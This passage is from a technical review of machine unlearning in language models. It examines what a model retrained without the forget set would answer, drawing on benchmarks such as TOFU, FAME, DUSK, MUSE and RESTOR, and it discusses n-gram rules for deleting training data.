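Most of the wrong answers that researchers have published from never-trained models are specific and show no sign of doubt. The never-trained models in *FAME* gave a full birth date and a full Berlin address, both false. Asked which film by the invented director José Carbonell Guardia won critical praise, one named "El Silencio del Bosque" (2018) and reported unanimous acclaim for its atmosphere and script. The correct film was "Raíces Profundas" (2012), praised for its narrative and depth. Lu and colleagues' never-trained model wrongly attributed a book titled "The X-Ray of Shadows" to a radiologist's son.

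*FAME*'s never-trained models started as the post-trained "Instruct" versions of Llama 3.2 and were then fine-tuned for five or ten passes over confident answers about invented actors. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this fine-tuning would override much of whatever the models had learned about declining to answer. Asking the Instruct models the same questions before fine-tuning would show how much.

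Some never-trained models don't produce a usable answer. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that its never-trained model produced degenerate repetition when given a TOFU question about Hsiao whose correct answer is membership of the LGBTQ+ community. The never-trained model of Kim and colleagues, which started from a different base model, answered such a question correctly. Repetition can arise when a program always picks the most likely next word and gets stuck in a loop, so it may reflect the settings more than anything the model learned about unfamiliar people. A method that matched this reference perfectly would have to reproduce the repetition, which is undesirable in an unlearned model.

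### Assistants that learn to decline

Post-training can teach a model to decline, apparently by using a signal the base model already has. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, ideally one per concept. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

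Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity features responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and a non-existent film called "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but the features also affected the chat version. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made refusals much rarer. The chat model normally declined to give Wilson Brown's details, but it made some up when the researchers strengthened the known-entity feature. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

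They also traced part of the mechanism. To retrieve a fact, later parts of the network attend to the name and extract information about it. The unknown-entity feature reduces this attention. A base model can therefore represent a name as unfamiliar and still invent an answer, because pretraining has not connected the signal to a refusal. Gemma's developers report that they included refusals in post-training to reduce hallucination.

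Anthropic reported in 2025 that declining to answer is the default in its Claude models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that promote a "can't answer" response are active in any conversation with the assistant, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress them. When researchers used the model as a plain text predictor, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which contains an unfamiliar name, with "Pickleball". It apologized and declined when asked the same thing as an assistant. For Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. The account is incomplete, since activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan.

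The default can fail when a name is familiar but the fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. When asked about a less well-known researcher, the model said that it couldn't name a paper with confidence. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example from May 2025, in which three popular chatbots each invented a title for Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got the year wrong. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

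Post-training may even reward such guesses. Kang and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a correct answer and $-3$ for a wrong one. The models guessed at random on unfamiliar questions when declining also scored $-3$, but increasingly declined when it scored 0. This is because a random guess among four options scores $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, which is better than $-3$ but worse than 0. Most public tests are closer to the first scheme, since they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

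An assistant retrained without Hsiao's profile would therefore probably decline to name the father's job, provided its post-training taught it to decline and the name seems unfamiliar. It might be less likely to decline questions about *FAME*'s invented actor Monica Hughes, because she shares her name with a real Canadian novelist.

The retrained assistant's behavior also depends on how its developers choose post-training examples. If they test what the new base model knows and use "I don't know" as the answer to questions it can't answer, as Kang and colleagues did for trivia, the model learns to decline questions about the removed material. If they reuse the old examples, some of their confident answers may depend on facts the new base model has never seen, which encourages it to guess.

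### When "I don't know" is a faithful match

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) argues directly that a model without the data would decline to answer. It first requires the unlearned model to be as uncertain about a fact as a model trained without it, measured by the entropy of the possible answers. It then reasons that a modern instruction-tuned model that doesn't hallucinate will refuse a question it can't answer, so refusal is a sign of unlearning. The second step assumes that the model doesn't hallucinate, but the never-trained models in TOFU and *FAME* do. Entropy is also a loose standard, because a model that assigns equal probability to "teacher" and "nurse" has the same entropy as one that assigns equal probability to "engineer" and "bricklayer".

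Papers from 2026 tend to argue from honesty instead. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) says a model should recognize what it no longer knows and say so consistently when the question is rephrased. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which concerns models that process both images and text, calls its goal "honest ignorance". It rejects both invented answers and refusals that hide intact knowledge. Its method therefore trains the model to suppress the answer and, separately, to imitate the refusals of a copy told to act ignorant.

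*FAME* takes the opposite view, calling refusal a "telltale sign" that the model has seen the data before. Its results for the smaller Llama model support this. The table compares the original and never-trained models with a model trained by an unlearning method to refuse questions about the forgotten actors. The last column gives the score of an attack that tries to tell whether particular data was in the training set, with 0.5 being chance.

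| Model | Word overlap, forgotten actors | Word overlap, actors in no training set | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 29.0 | 0.935 |
| Never-trained | 29.2 | 28.6 | 0.499 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.1 | 19.7 | 0.911 |

The never-trained model treats the forgotten actors and the other strangers alike. The model trained to refuse almost never produces anything like a normal answer about the forgotten actors, but its score on the other strangers suggests that it still makes up answers about many of them, so these refusals don't match the never-trained model's behavior. They also don't hide the earlier exposure, since the attack detects the forgotten data almost as well as before unlearning. In the larger model, the same method left the overlap on forgotten actors at 32.4, so that model probably refused much less often.

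An assistant can reveal whom it has unlearned by refusing questions about them more often than questions about strangers. Suppose it declines 30% of questions about strangers but every question about people it has unlearned. If an outsider initially thinks a name is equally likely to belong to either group, one refusal raises the probability that the person has been unlearned to $1/(1+0.3)$, or 77%. Three independent refusals raise it to 97%.

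Answering "I don't know" matches the retrained model's behavior if retraining would include post-training that teaches the model to decline, the retrained model wouldn't recognize the name, and the cues in the prompt don't suggest an answer. The unlearned model should then decline about as often as it does for comparable people who were never in the data. If retraining would stop at pretraining, or end with fine-tuning on confident answers, the retrained model would usually produce a fluent false biography, and the unlearned model would have to do the same to match it.

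*Cascade* (2026) compares unlearned models' answers about the job of Hsiao's father. The model unlearned with its own method replied "I'm not sure I can help with that", word for word one of the hundred refusals written for TOFU. Of six other methods, one produced gibberish, one still answered "civil engineer" and one said "engineer". The other three named a bricklayer, a software engineer and a construction worker. *Cascade* classes these invented jobs as fabrication and the refusal as clean, but an invented job is probably closer to what TOFU's never-trained model would answer.

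But a wrong answer doesn't prove forgetting either. All three invented jobs are in construction or engineering, which could be chance or a remnant of "civil engineer". Similarly, *FAME* reports that an unlearned model gave Monica Hughes a false birth date, 1987-01-18, with the right year. One way to check is to sample many answers from the unlearned and never-trained models and see whether the unlearned model's errors are closer to the truth than the never-trained model's.

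Refusing isn't always the more honest response. TOFU's list of refusals includes "That hasn't been included in my training data", which is false when an unlearned model gives it in answer to a question about the forget set. Developers still have a good reason to prefer refusals for questions about real people, because a false biography can harm the person it describes. They have to defend this preference as their own policy, since a model retrained without the forget set might well produce the false biography.

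## Correct answers learned from other documents

A never-trained model can sometimes answer questions about the forget set correctly because it learned the same facts from other documents. When the forget set is a newspaper report, for example, other sources have usually covered the same event, and a model retrained without the report can learn about the event from them.

Jeung and colleagues give the example of a newspaper reporting that a 6.2-magnitude earthquake struck Tokyo on Monday, while Wikipedia describes a strong tremor in the Japanese capital at the start of the week. Suppose the newspaper report is the forget set. The earthquake itself is a shared fact, because both texts state it. The magnitude is a unique fact. It appears only in the report, and nothing in the Wikipedia sentence would help a model work it out. The day is probably an inferred fact. Only the report names Monday,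 but a model that has learned "the start of the week" is likely to answer "Monday" anyway. (Jeung and colleagues describe the location, magnitude and timing as common to both texts, although their Wikipedia sentence leaves out the magnitude.)

### Dropping one document out of five

Jeung and colleagues designed DUSK, a benchmark of invented professors, to control which documents state which facts. They produced five documents in different styles: career timelines, feature stories, interviews, news reports and lists. The documents describe 120 professors. Sixty appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 who appear in no other. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all five documents to get the original model, and on four of them to get the never-trained model. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, from 0 to 100.

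| Model | Facts unique to the dropped document | Facts in all five documents | Facts unique to one of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 |
| Never-trained | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 |

The never-trained model rarely answers questions correctly about the 12 professors who appeared only in the dropped document, but it does about as well as the original model on the 60 shared professors. Both models do best on shared facts, probably because those facts were repeated more often in training. Training made five passes over the data, so the original model was trained on a description of each shared professor 25 times, and the never-trained model 20 times. For a professor who appeared in only one remaining document, the count was five for both models.

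The never-trained model can learn facts in the dropped document from other documents, but it was never trained on the dropped document's sentences, so Jeung and colleagues test separately whether a model can continue passages from it. They also point out that these shared facts complicate attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. The never-trained model has already learned about 60 of the 72 professors in the dropped document, so it may predict that document more easily than one about people absent from its training data. This could lead an attack to wrongly classify the dropped document as training data. Jeung and colleagues therefore compare the attack's success on an unlearned model with its success on the never-trained model.

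None of the nine unlearning methods tested reproduced the never-trained model's pattern. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the forget set less probable, reduced the score to 24.3 on unique facts and 50.7 on shared facts. RMU kept more of the shared facts (74.0) but also more of the unique ones (55.1). Most methods damaged shared facts proportionally more than facts found only in the other four documents. This makes sense because the methods suppress everything in the dropped document, including facts that other documents support. The researchers ran each method until its score in the last column of the table fell below 70, so the stopping rule itself required some damage.

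DUSK is a simple case because each shared fact has four other complete descriptions. In a real corpus, a fact might have thousands of other sources, or its only other source might be a passing mention or a near-copy of the deleted text.

### Novels, fan pages and news

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on real text. Their book task used Harry Potter novels as the forget set and articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki as the retain set. Their news task split BBC articles randomly between the two sets. GPT-4 wrote questions and answers from excerpts, and ROUGE measured how closely each model's answers matched GPT-4's.

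| Task and model | Forget-set questions | Retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|
| Books, original | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Books, never-trained | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| News, original | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| News, never-trained | 33.1 | 55.0 |

The never-trained models get about half the original models' scores on text they weren't fine-tuned on. As with TOFU, some of their scores may come from shared wording and lucky guesses.

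The never-trained model scores lower on the books than on the news, even though the fan wiki is about the same novels. The type of question may explain this. One question asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the answer is that there's more in the frying pan. A fan wiki is more likely to explain who Petunia is than to record this remark. In the news task, the articles are split at random, so two articles about the same story can end up on opposite sides of the split.

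The base models may also have known some answers already. Lee and colleagues chose base models that hadn't trained on the novels or the articles, but these models could still have trained on other texts about the same subjects. Klochkov (2025), in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models*, quotes a question from the news task about which three nuclear power plants Germany took offline. The answer is Isar 2, Emsland and Neckarwestheim 2. Germany had scheduled these to be its last three reactors years before they closed in 2023, so a base model could have learned their names from much older text. Testing the base models on the questions before fine-tuning would show how much they already knew.

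Because the never-trained models score around 30, an unlearned model that scores 0 has forgotten too much. The methods Lee and colleagues tested include gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and makes them less likely. Without safeguards, both methods scored 0 on the forget-set questions in both tasks, and they also scored 0 on the retain-set questions. Klochkov pushed another method until the model's score on the news questions was 24.8, below the never-trained model's 33.1. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell from 40.0% to 19.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports that no method it compared on the news task reached the never-trained model's level of forgetting while keeping more than two-thirds of the original model's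 usefulness.

It is even harder to exclude every source when the forget set is a whole period of history. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931. AI Beat (2026) reports that the model's answers nevertheless contain some information about Franklin Roosevelt and the Second World War, and that the researchers accept that their date filter is imperfect. Only some of this information is evidence of a leak. Roosevelt ran for vice president in 1920 and became governor of New York in 1929, so the model could have learned those facts from text that belonged in the corpus, but not that he was a wartime president.

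### Shared, inferred and unique facts in Wikipedia

A cleaner test starts from random weights, so no earlier training can supply the answers. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model with one billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. Their design, called NULLs, is meant to let developers switch off what the model learned from a single article.

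NULLs divides the neurons in certain layers into two groups. Each of these layers has 500 "backbone" neurons, which are active for every article, and 8,000 "sink" neurons. An article's title determines a fixed, random-looking selection of 100 sinks, and the other sinks are off while the model trains on that article. Each sink is therefore active for one article in 80, or about 75,000 of the six million. When an article states a fact that no other article does, training initially pushes both the backbone and the article's sinks to encode it. But all the other articles keep changing the backbone, which interferes with the new fact, while far fewer of them change the article's sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. After that, encoding it in the backbone would do little to reduce the training loss, and any trace of it there fades. When many articles state a fact, they reinforce it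 in the backbone instead. To unlearn an article, developers turn off its sinks, with no further training.

Ghosal and colleagues had GPT-5 turn sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. They counted a model as knowing a fact if its truth ratio, with the right answer in the numerator, was above 1. They classed a fact as shared if software that compares meanings found it in more than one article. To divide up the remaining facts, they trained a model without the target articles. They classed a fact as unique if this never-trained model's truth ratio was below 1 and as inferred if it was above 1.

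They then switched off each target article's sinks and turned on those of the most similar article. The truth ratio for unique facts fell sharply, as it did with retraining, while the ratios for shared and inferred facts hardly changed. When they applied gradient ascent and NPO to an ordinary model, knowledge of shared facts fell at about the same rate as knowledge of unique facts.

Ghosal and colleagues define inferred facts as the ones the never-trained model gets right, so its success on them is not a finding. The label also doesn't establish that the model inferred anything. It may have followed a cue in the question, or learned the fact from another article that the software failed to match. A truth ratio above 1 only means that the model gives the right answer a higher length-adjusted likelihood than it gives the wrong answers on average. Suppose the right answer gets 0.2 and four wrong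 answers get 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The wrong answers average 0.175, so the truth ratio is 1.14 and the fact counts as inferred, but the model would still choose the wrong answer with a likelihood of 0.4.

The experiment shows that the model with its sinks off gets roughly the same article-specific facts right as a separately trained model that never saw the article. This is useful evidence because an unlearning method could easily have removed the inferred facts too. A developer who checked only whether the model had stopped answering questions about the article might even have preferred that result.

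In the second experiment, which used a much larger source, Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on the seven Harry Potter books and C4, a large collection of web pages. They grouped the web pages into 5,000 topics and treated the books as one more source with its own sinks. For the never-trained model, they used C4 alone.

With the books' sinks off, the model predicted the text of the books as well as the never-trained model did, and it had a similar truth ratio on 200 questions about their content. With the sinks on, it did better on both. When given the opening words of the first book, about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley of Privet Drive, the model mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with the sinks on, but wrote about a city council with them off. However, the large sample of web pages used to train both this model and the never-trained one almost certainly included some about Harry Potter.

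When the researchers tried to bring the knowledge back by fine-tuning on part of the books, the switched-off model also relearned about as fast as the never-trained one, whereas ten training steps or fewer reversed unlearning by NPO. One practical limit of the design is that developers have to decide before training what counts as a source. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested requests that cut across those divisions, or whether the separation survives post-training.

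### Facts that follow from other facts

Deleting every statement of a fact can leave behind other facts that imply it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, someone can still infer that Mount Fuji is a volcano. The inference isn't certain, since meteorites form craters too, but a summit crater makes a volcano very likely.

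To measure how often this happens, they selected 200 facts already stored in each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and applied five unlearning methods in several versions. They then queried the unlearned model about related people, places and organizations, following chains of up to three facts, and kept the statements it confirmed with reasonable confidence. Another language model, o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how easily the target fact could be inferred from these statements alone. The effectiveness score is the average relative fall in this rating after unlearning, so a fall from 5 to 4 scores 0.2.

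In most cases, the effectiveness score was at least 20% lower when the judge's input included the related facts than when it included only the model's confidence in the target fact. In more than half of cases, it was over 30% lower. The score for one version of NPO on the Llama model fell from 0.181 to 0.010, eliminating nearly all of its apparent effect.

Some of the deductions are weak. After unlearning, the Llama model no longer assigned high confidence to the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. It still answered that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the deleted fact from these two facts, but an architect can work for a property company without designing all its buildings. The scores therefore reflect plausible guesses as well as deductions. Wei, Niu and colleagues found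 that the judge's ratings on 50 facts correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

The study did not compare the unlearned models with a never-trained model. A model trained without any statement that Mount Fuji is a volcano would still learn about its crater. By the study's definition, unlearning succeeds only if a strong reasoner can't recover the target from what the model still knows. The never-trained model might fail this test, because a reasoner might infer from the crater that Mount Fuji is a volcano. To make an unlearned model pass, developers may have to remove true facts about Mount Fuji that retraining would keep. This could be justified for dangerous knowledge, but it is a different goal from making the model behave as if the forget set had never been used.

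It's also unclear whether a never-trained model would make such deductions without an outside judge. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models on invented facts in separate documents. For example, one document might state that Russ is married to Hay and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models recalled each fact when asked about it separately, but when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born, their accuracy was no better than chance. They usually answered correctly if they could write out the intermediate steps.

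Models' immediate answers were more often correct when the two facts had appeared in the same document, or when one of them came from pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favorite language. This suggests that fine-tuning references built on invented people may underestimate how often a model can deduce an answer, because all the relevant facts are new. A pretraining reference may do better on the Mount Fuji example, especially if it can reason in writing before it answers.

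Models can also infer a fact during training from many small hints. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with meaningless labels, such as "City 50337". None of the examples named the hidden city, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away from it. The fine-tuned models could often identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country or food. Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them essentially failed, so the models had probably worked out the location during fine-tuning and not while answering.

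The models had about 5,000 distance examples for each city, far more than a corpus is likely to contain about a private person. The paper also reports that this kind of inference is unreliable, particularly when a small model has to learn something complex. But because models can sometimes infer a fact this way, a search for sentences that state the fact, or for two facts that together imply it, can fail to explain why a never-trained model answers correctly.

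### When the forget set is false

The cases so far assume that the forget set is true and that the original model learned something from it. If the forget set is false, the never-trained model can answer more questions correctly than the original. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) studied this case with 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and trained Llama 3 8B further on them. Because the false passages came last, the never-trained model was Llama 3 8B before this extra training.

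The never-trained model answered 65.84% of the questions correctly. The next table gives some of the accuracies *RESTOR* reports after training on the false passages and after two attempts to unlearn them. Each passage contained five false facts about one person, and some versions also included true facts about unrelated subjects.

| Unrelated true facts per passage | After training on false passages | After gradient ascent | After NPO |
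|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.46% | 49.32% | 63.12% |
| 5 | 50.71% | 42.17% | 64.92% |
| 25 | 44.45% | 38.03% | 63.91% |

The false passages did more damage when they also contained unrelated true facts. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that longer and more varied text makes the false claims more effective. NPO brought the model almost back to the never-trained model's accuracy without access to the correct answers. The extra training must therefore have suppressed the correct facts without erasing them. Gradient ascent made the model less accurate than it had been before unlearning.

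One version of the experiment used passages with 20 unrelated facts each. On questions that the never-trained model got right and the corrupted model got wrong, gradient ascent removed the corrupted model's wrong answer in nearly 88% of cases, but it usually substituted another wrong answer and restored the correct one in only 21%. NPO removed about 94% of the wrong answers and restored the correct one in 73% of cases. A test that checked only whether the false claims were gone would have rated gradient ascent nearly as good as NPO. A refusal to say where Mandela was born would also pass that test, although the never-trained model answers that question correctly.

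In another experiment, the researchers replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with the names of five famous people, so a "John" might become Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on questions about these five people fell from 67.28% to 30.86%, and none of the three unlearning methods they tried raised it above 33%. The never-trained model's behavior is still the right target here, but these methods don't reach it.

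### Tracing a correct answer to its source

Suppose a model trained without a particular document about Mount Fuji still answers that Fuji is a volcano, and a researcher wants to know why. Each possible explanation predicts different conditions under which the answer will change, so the researcher can test the explanations in turn, starting with the one that takes the least work to test.

1. **Change the name.** Ask the same question about a few dozen invented Japanese mountains, and sample several answers for each. If the model calls 90% of them volcanoes, its answer about Fuji could easily come from cues. The invented names should resemble the real one, and in a synthetic dataset they should come from the same recipe. Cues probably explain why TOFU's never-trained model, as tested in *Forget What Comes Next*, correctly gives an author's gender and birthplace but not the parents' occupations.

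2. **Search the retained text.** Look for the name, its variants and translations near the answer, then for paraphrases. With a fine-tuning reference, the search has to include the base model's pretraining data. If that data is secret, ask the base model the question instead. A match shows that the model could have learned the fact from another document, but not that it did.

3. **Remove the matching documents and retrain.** If the model now calls Fuji a volcano no more often than it does the invented mountains, those documents were needed for the answer. This is affordable for a small fine-tuning reference. With a model like NULLs, a researcher could turn off the articles' sinks instead. Ghosal and colleagues suggest using sinks to measure what each source contributes, but they have not yet established that such measurements are reliable.

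4. **Look for facts that imply the answer.** Ask the model whether Fuji has a crater and how craters form, then repeat the original question with and without written reasoning. If it gets the answer only when it reasons, and the reasoning relies on the crater, deduction is the likely explanation. An immediate answer is harder to interpret, because models can sometimes combine facts without writing out the steps. Retraining without the text about the crater is a stronger test.

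5. **Remove several possible sources together.** The model may have both read that Fuji is a volcano and learned about its crater. Removing either source alone might then change nothing, which would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. If the model still singles out Fuji after losing both, the search has probably missed a document, or the model has pieced the answer together from scattered hints, as it did with the distances to Paris.

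## What counts as removing the data

To train a model without a text, someone first has to find every copy of it in the training data. This requires a rule for when two texts count as the same, and different rules produce different never-trained models. Benchmarks built on invented people mostly avoid this problem, but it is much harder to avoid with web text, because web pages contain quotes, copies and slightly altered versions of one another.

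### Rules for matching texts

Most matching rules compare n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, use a simple version. A sequence $x$ is an n-gram member of a dataset $D$ if it shares at least one n-gram with some text $d$ in $D$:

$$\exists\, d \in D:\; \mathrm{grams}_n(x) \cap \mathrm{grams}_n(d) \neq \varnothing.$$

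Suppose one page has the eight-word sentence "The old bridge at Visby closed in 1962" and another has the same sentence with "shut" instead of "closed". If each word is one token, the longest run they share is the five words "The old bridge at Visby". An exact filter sets $n$ to the full length of eight, so it deletes the first sentence and keeps the second. A 5-gram filter deletes both. Neither filter would catch a page that gives the same fact in different words.

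There is no standard value of $n$. Liu and colleagues note that Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens when it checked Llama 3's training data for test questions, while OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Some rules compare whole documents instead. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched the web collection C4 for shared runs of 50 tokens and, separately, for pairs of nearly identical documents. Of the documents that the second search removed, 23% shared no 50-token run with another document. Many of these near-duplicates came from templates. For example, two flight advertisements differed in little more than their dates, airports and countries.

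A model can memorize a passage from imperfect copies of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted made-up 100-token sequences into books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. Their attack for detecting training data scored 0.59 when a sequence appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared ten times, where 0.5 is chance. When nine of the ten copies had four tokens changed, the score was still 0.87. In The Pile, a common training corpus, almost 30% of the repeated sequences they examined also had a copy with at most four tokens changed, which a filter for exact matches would not remove.

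### Retraining without the memorized passages

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when developers delete passages by such rules and retrain from scratch. They trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages from the FineWeb-Edu dataset. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 word for word. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 sequences.

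Next, they deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data by sliding a 50-token window along the whole corpus and removing every window that shared an $n$-gram with any of the sequences. They then trained a new model from random weights on the remaining data. They repeated this for several values of $n$ and four model sizes. The table shows the share of deleted sequences that each retrained model still completed word for word.

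| Parameters | Exact filter (n = 50) | n = 20 | n = 10 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 million | 47.9% | 9.8% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 774 million | 40.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 1.6 billion | 40.1% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 2.8 billion | 40.7% | 8.7% | 2.5% | 1.0% |

With exact removal, the 1.6-billion-parameter model still completed about 60,700 of the deleted sequences. With the 5-gram filter, it completed about 1,650. (Liu and colleagues report similar results for 100-token sequences, but their table repeats the four percentages for this model exactly, which looks like a copying error.)

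The stricter filters also deleted much more text. The exact filter removed about 0.05% of the tokens and the 10-gram filter 1.6%, but the 5-gram filter removed 31%. The memorized sequences total 7.6 million tokens, but deleting everything that shared a five-token run with them removed about 10 billion, because many such runs are ordinary phrases or parts of lists that appear all over the web.

### What the retrained models still completed

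Most of the sequences that Liu and colleagues print as examples of text surviving exact removal are boilerplate, such as surname pages from a family-history site, citations generated by a study-guide site and a widely copied definition of dyslexia. Famous texts also survived. The retrained model could still complete a passage from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, and the training data still contained slightly different versions of it. One had "where in" for "wherein" and an ellipsis in place of a few words. Another had "state" in lowercase and lacked a comma. Each change was enough to break a 50-token match.

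As the filter became stricter, a larger share of the surviving sequences were patterns rather than quotations. The sequences that survived the 5-gram filter include the ten times table, the alphabet, a run of calendar dates and an alphabetical list of US states. The alphabet is hard to delete because its letters can have different separators. "A - B - C" and "A | B | C" have no two-token run in common, so a filter that removes one can miss the other, and a model can learn the order from the remaining version and apply it to the deleted one.

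Three rough measures support this shift. With stricter filters, the original GPT-2 XL could also complete a larger share of the surviving sequences, as could a model trained on a separate part of the web data, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro classified a larger share as patterns. The first two measures are imperfect because those models' training data may contain the same boilerplate.

Liu and colleagues found no creative generalization, meaning a completion that neither a similar text nor a recognizable pattern could explain. They read samples of the surviving sequences and searched the training data for texts similar to a few of them, finding near-duplicates for each one. The search was too resource-intensive to run on more than a handful, so it can't rule out rare exceptions among the tens of thousands of sequences, and larger models might behave differently.

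A replication found an even higher rate. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) took 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, had memorized. They replaced all the training text containing exact copies of these sequences, then retrained the model on 210 billion tokens. The new model started from the same random weights and otherwise trained on nearly the same data in the same order. It still completed 74.4% of the sequences, although an appendix describes the result only as above 60%. Bordt and Pawelczyk ran nine other experiments in the same training run and checked that none of them put the sequences back.

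The replication used only exact removal, so it doesn't show how far a stricter filter would have reduced the rate. The examples of memorized text include software licenses and advertisements for the genealogy company Ancestry. Such texts exist in huge numbers of copies that differ by a year or surname, which may explain much of the difference from 40%. The OLMo model was also trained on six times as much text, so there were more chances for a near-duplicate to appear in its training data.

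### Was the text really gone?

Liu and colleagues conclude from their experiment that unlearning can't guarantee a model won't produce deleted text, because even the retrained models produced some of it. They also conclude that n-gram membership misses texts that most people would consider copies. If the second conclusion is right, many of the deleted passages remained in the training data in some form, and the retrained model was not a proper never-trained model for them.

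The right conclusion depends on the request. Suppose a school asks a developer to remove its web page, which quotes the Sixth Amendment. A model retrained without the page should still be able to recite the amendment, and an unlearned model that can't has lost something the school never asked to remove. Now suppose a poet asks for a poem to be removed, and the exact filter misses a copy with one comma left out. The retrained model can recite the poem because it trained on that copy, so it is a poor reference for this request. For the alphabet, only the first conclusion makes sense, because a developer would have to delete nearly every alphabetical list to stop a model from reciting it.

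The matching rule can also change how an unlearning method is judged. Suppose an unlearned version of the 1.6-billion-parameter model completes none of the 151,598 sequences. It fails to complete about 60,700 sequences that it should if the reference is the model retrained after exact removal, but about 1,650 if the reference is the model retrained after the 5-gram filter.

The strictest filter isn't necessarily the best, because a model trained on only 69% of the corpus may differ from the original in many ways unrelated to the passages. Even a strict filter can also miss deliberately disguised text. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens, including part of a news article and a company blog post, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. In some copies they replaced tokens at random positions, and in others they randomly changed the case of letters,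 which changes how a model splits words into tokens. After fine-tuning on such copies, models could often reproduce the original text. Even a model with 500 million parameters did so when each token had a 50% chance of being replaced. A third approach, which split a text into overlapping pieces surrounded by random tokens, mostly failed when the pieces were short.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a better measure of overlap wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Only someone who had the original could have made the altered copies, but a definition based on matching runs of text doesn't account for how the training texts were produced. Ordinary web pages are rarely altered this heavily. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a text from data that contains no long passage from it.

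### Requests that name a song or a book

The experiments so far start from known passages. But a songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song usually can't list the documents the model learned it from. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to turn such a request into a forget set. Its benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 songs from the US Billboard charts and 50 books. An unlearned model should stop reproducing the work named in a request word for word but still answer questions about it, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep.

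Copies of a song can be hard to recognize. Parts of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Across their search, Jha and colleagues found its words in a Python file, a programming answer that used them as filler, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Matching runs of at least five words from the corpus cover 94% of the song, but runs of at least 25 words cover only 56%. A developer who deletes only documents with long matches would leave many fragments behind.

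About 20% of "Red Terror", a song by The Weeknd, matches runs of seven or more words in a corpus that predates it. Jha and colleagues trace the overlap to a poem from 1910 that the song quotes. A developer who deleted every short match with the song would therefore remove part of the poem from the corpus.

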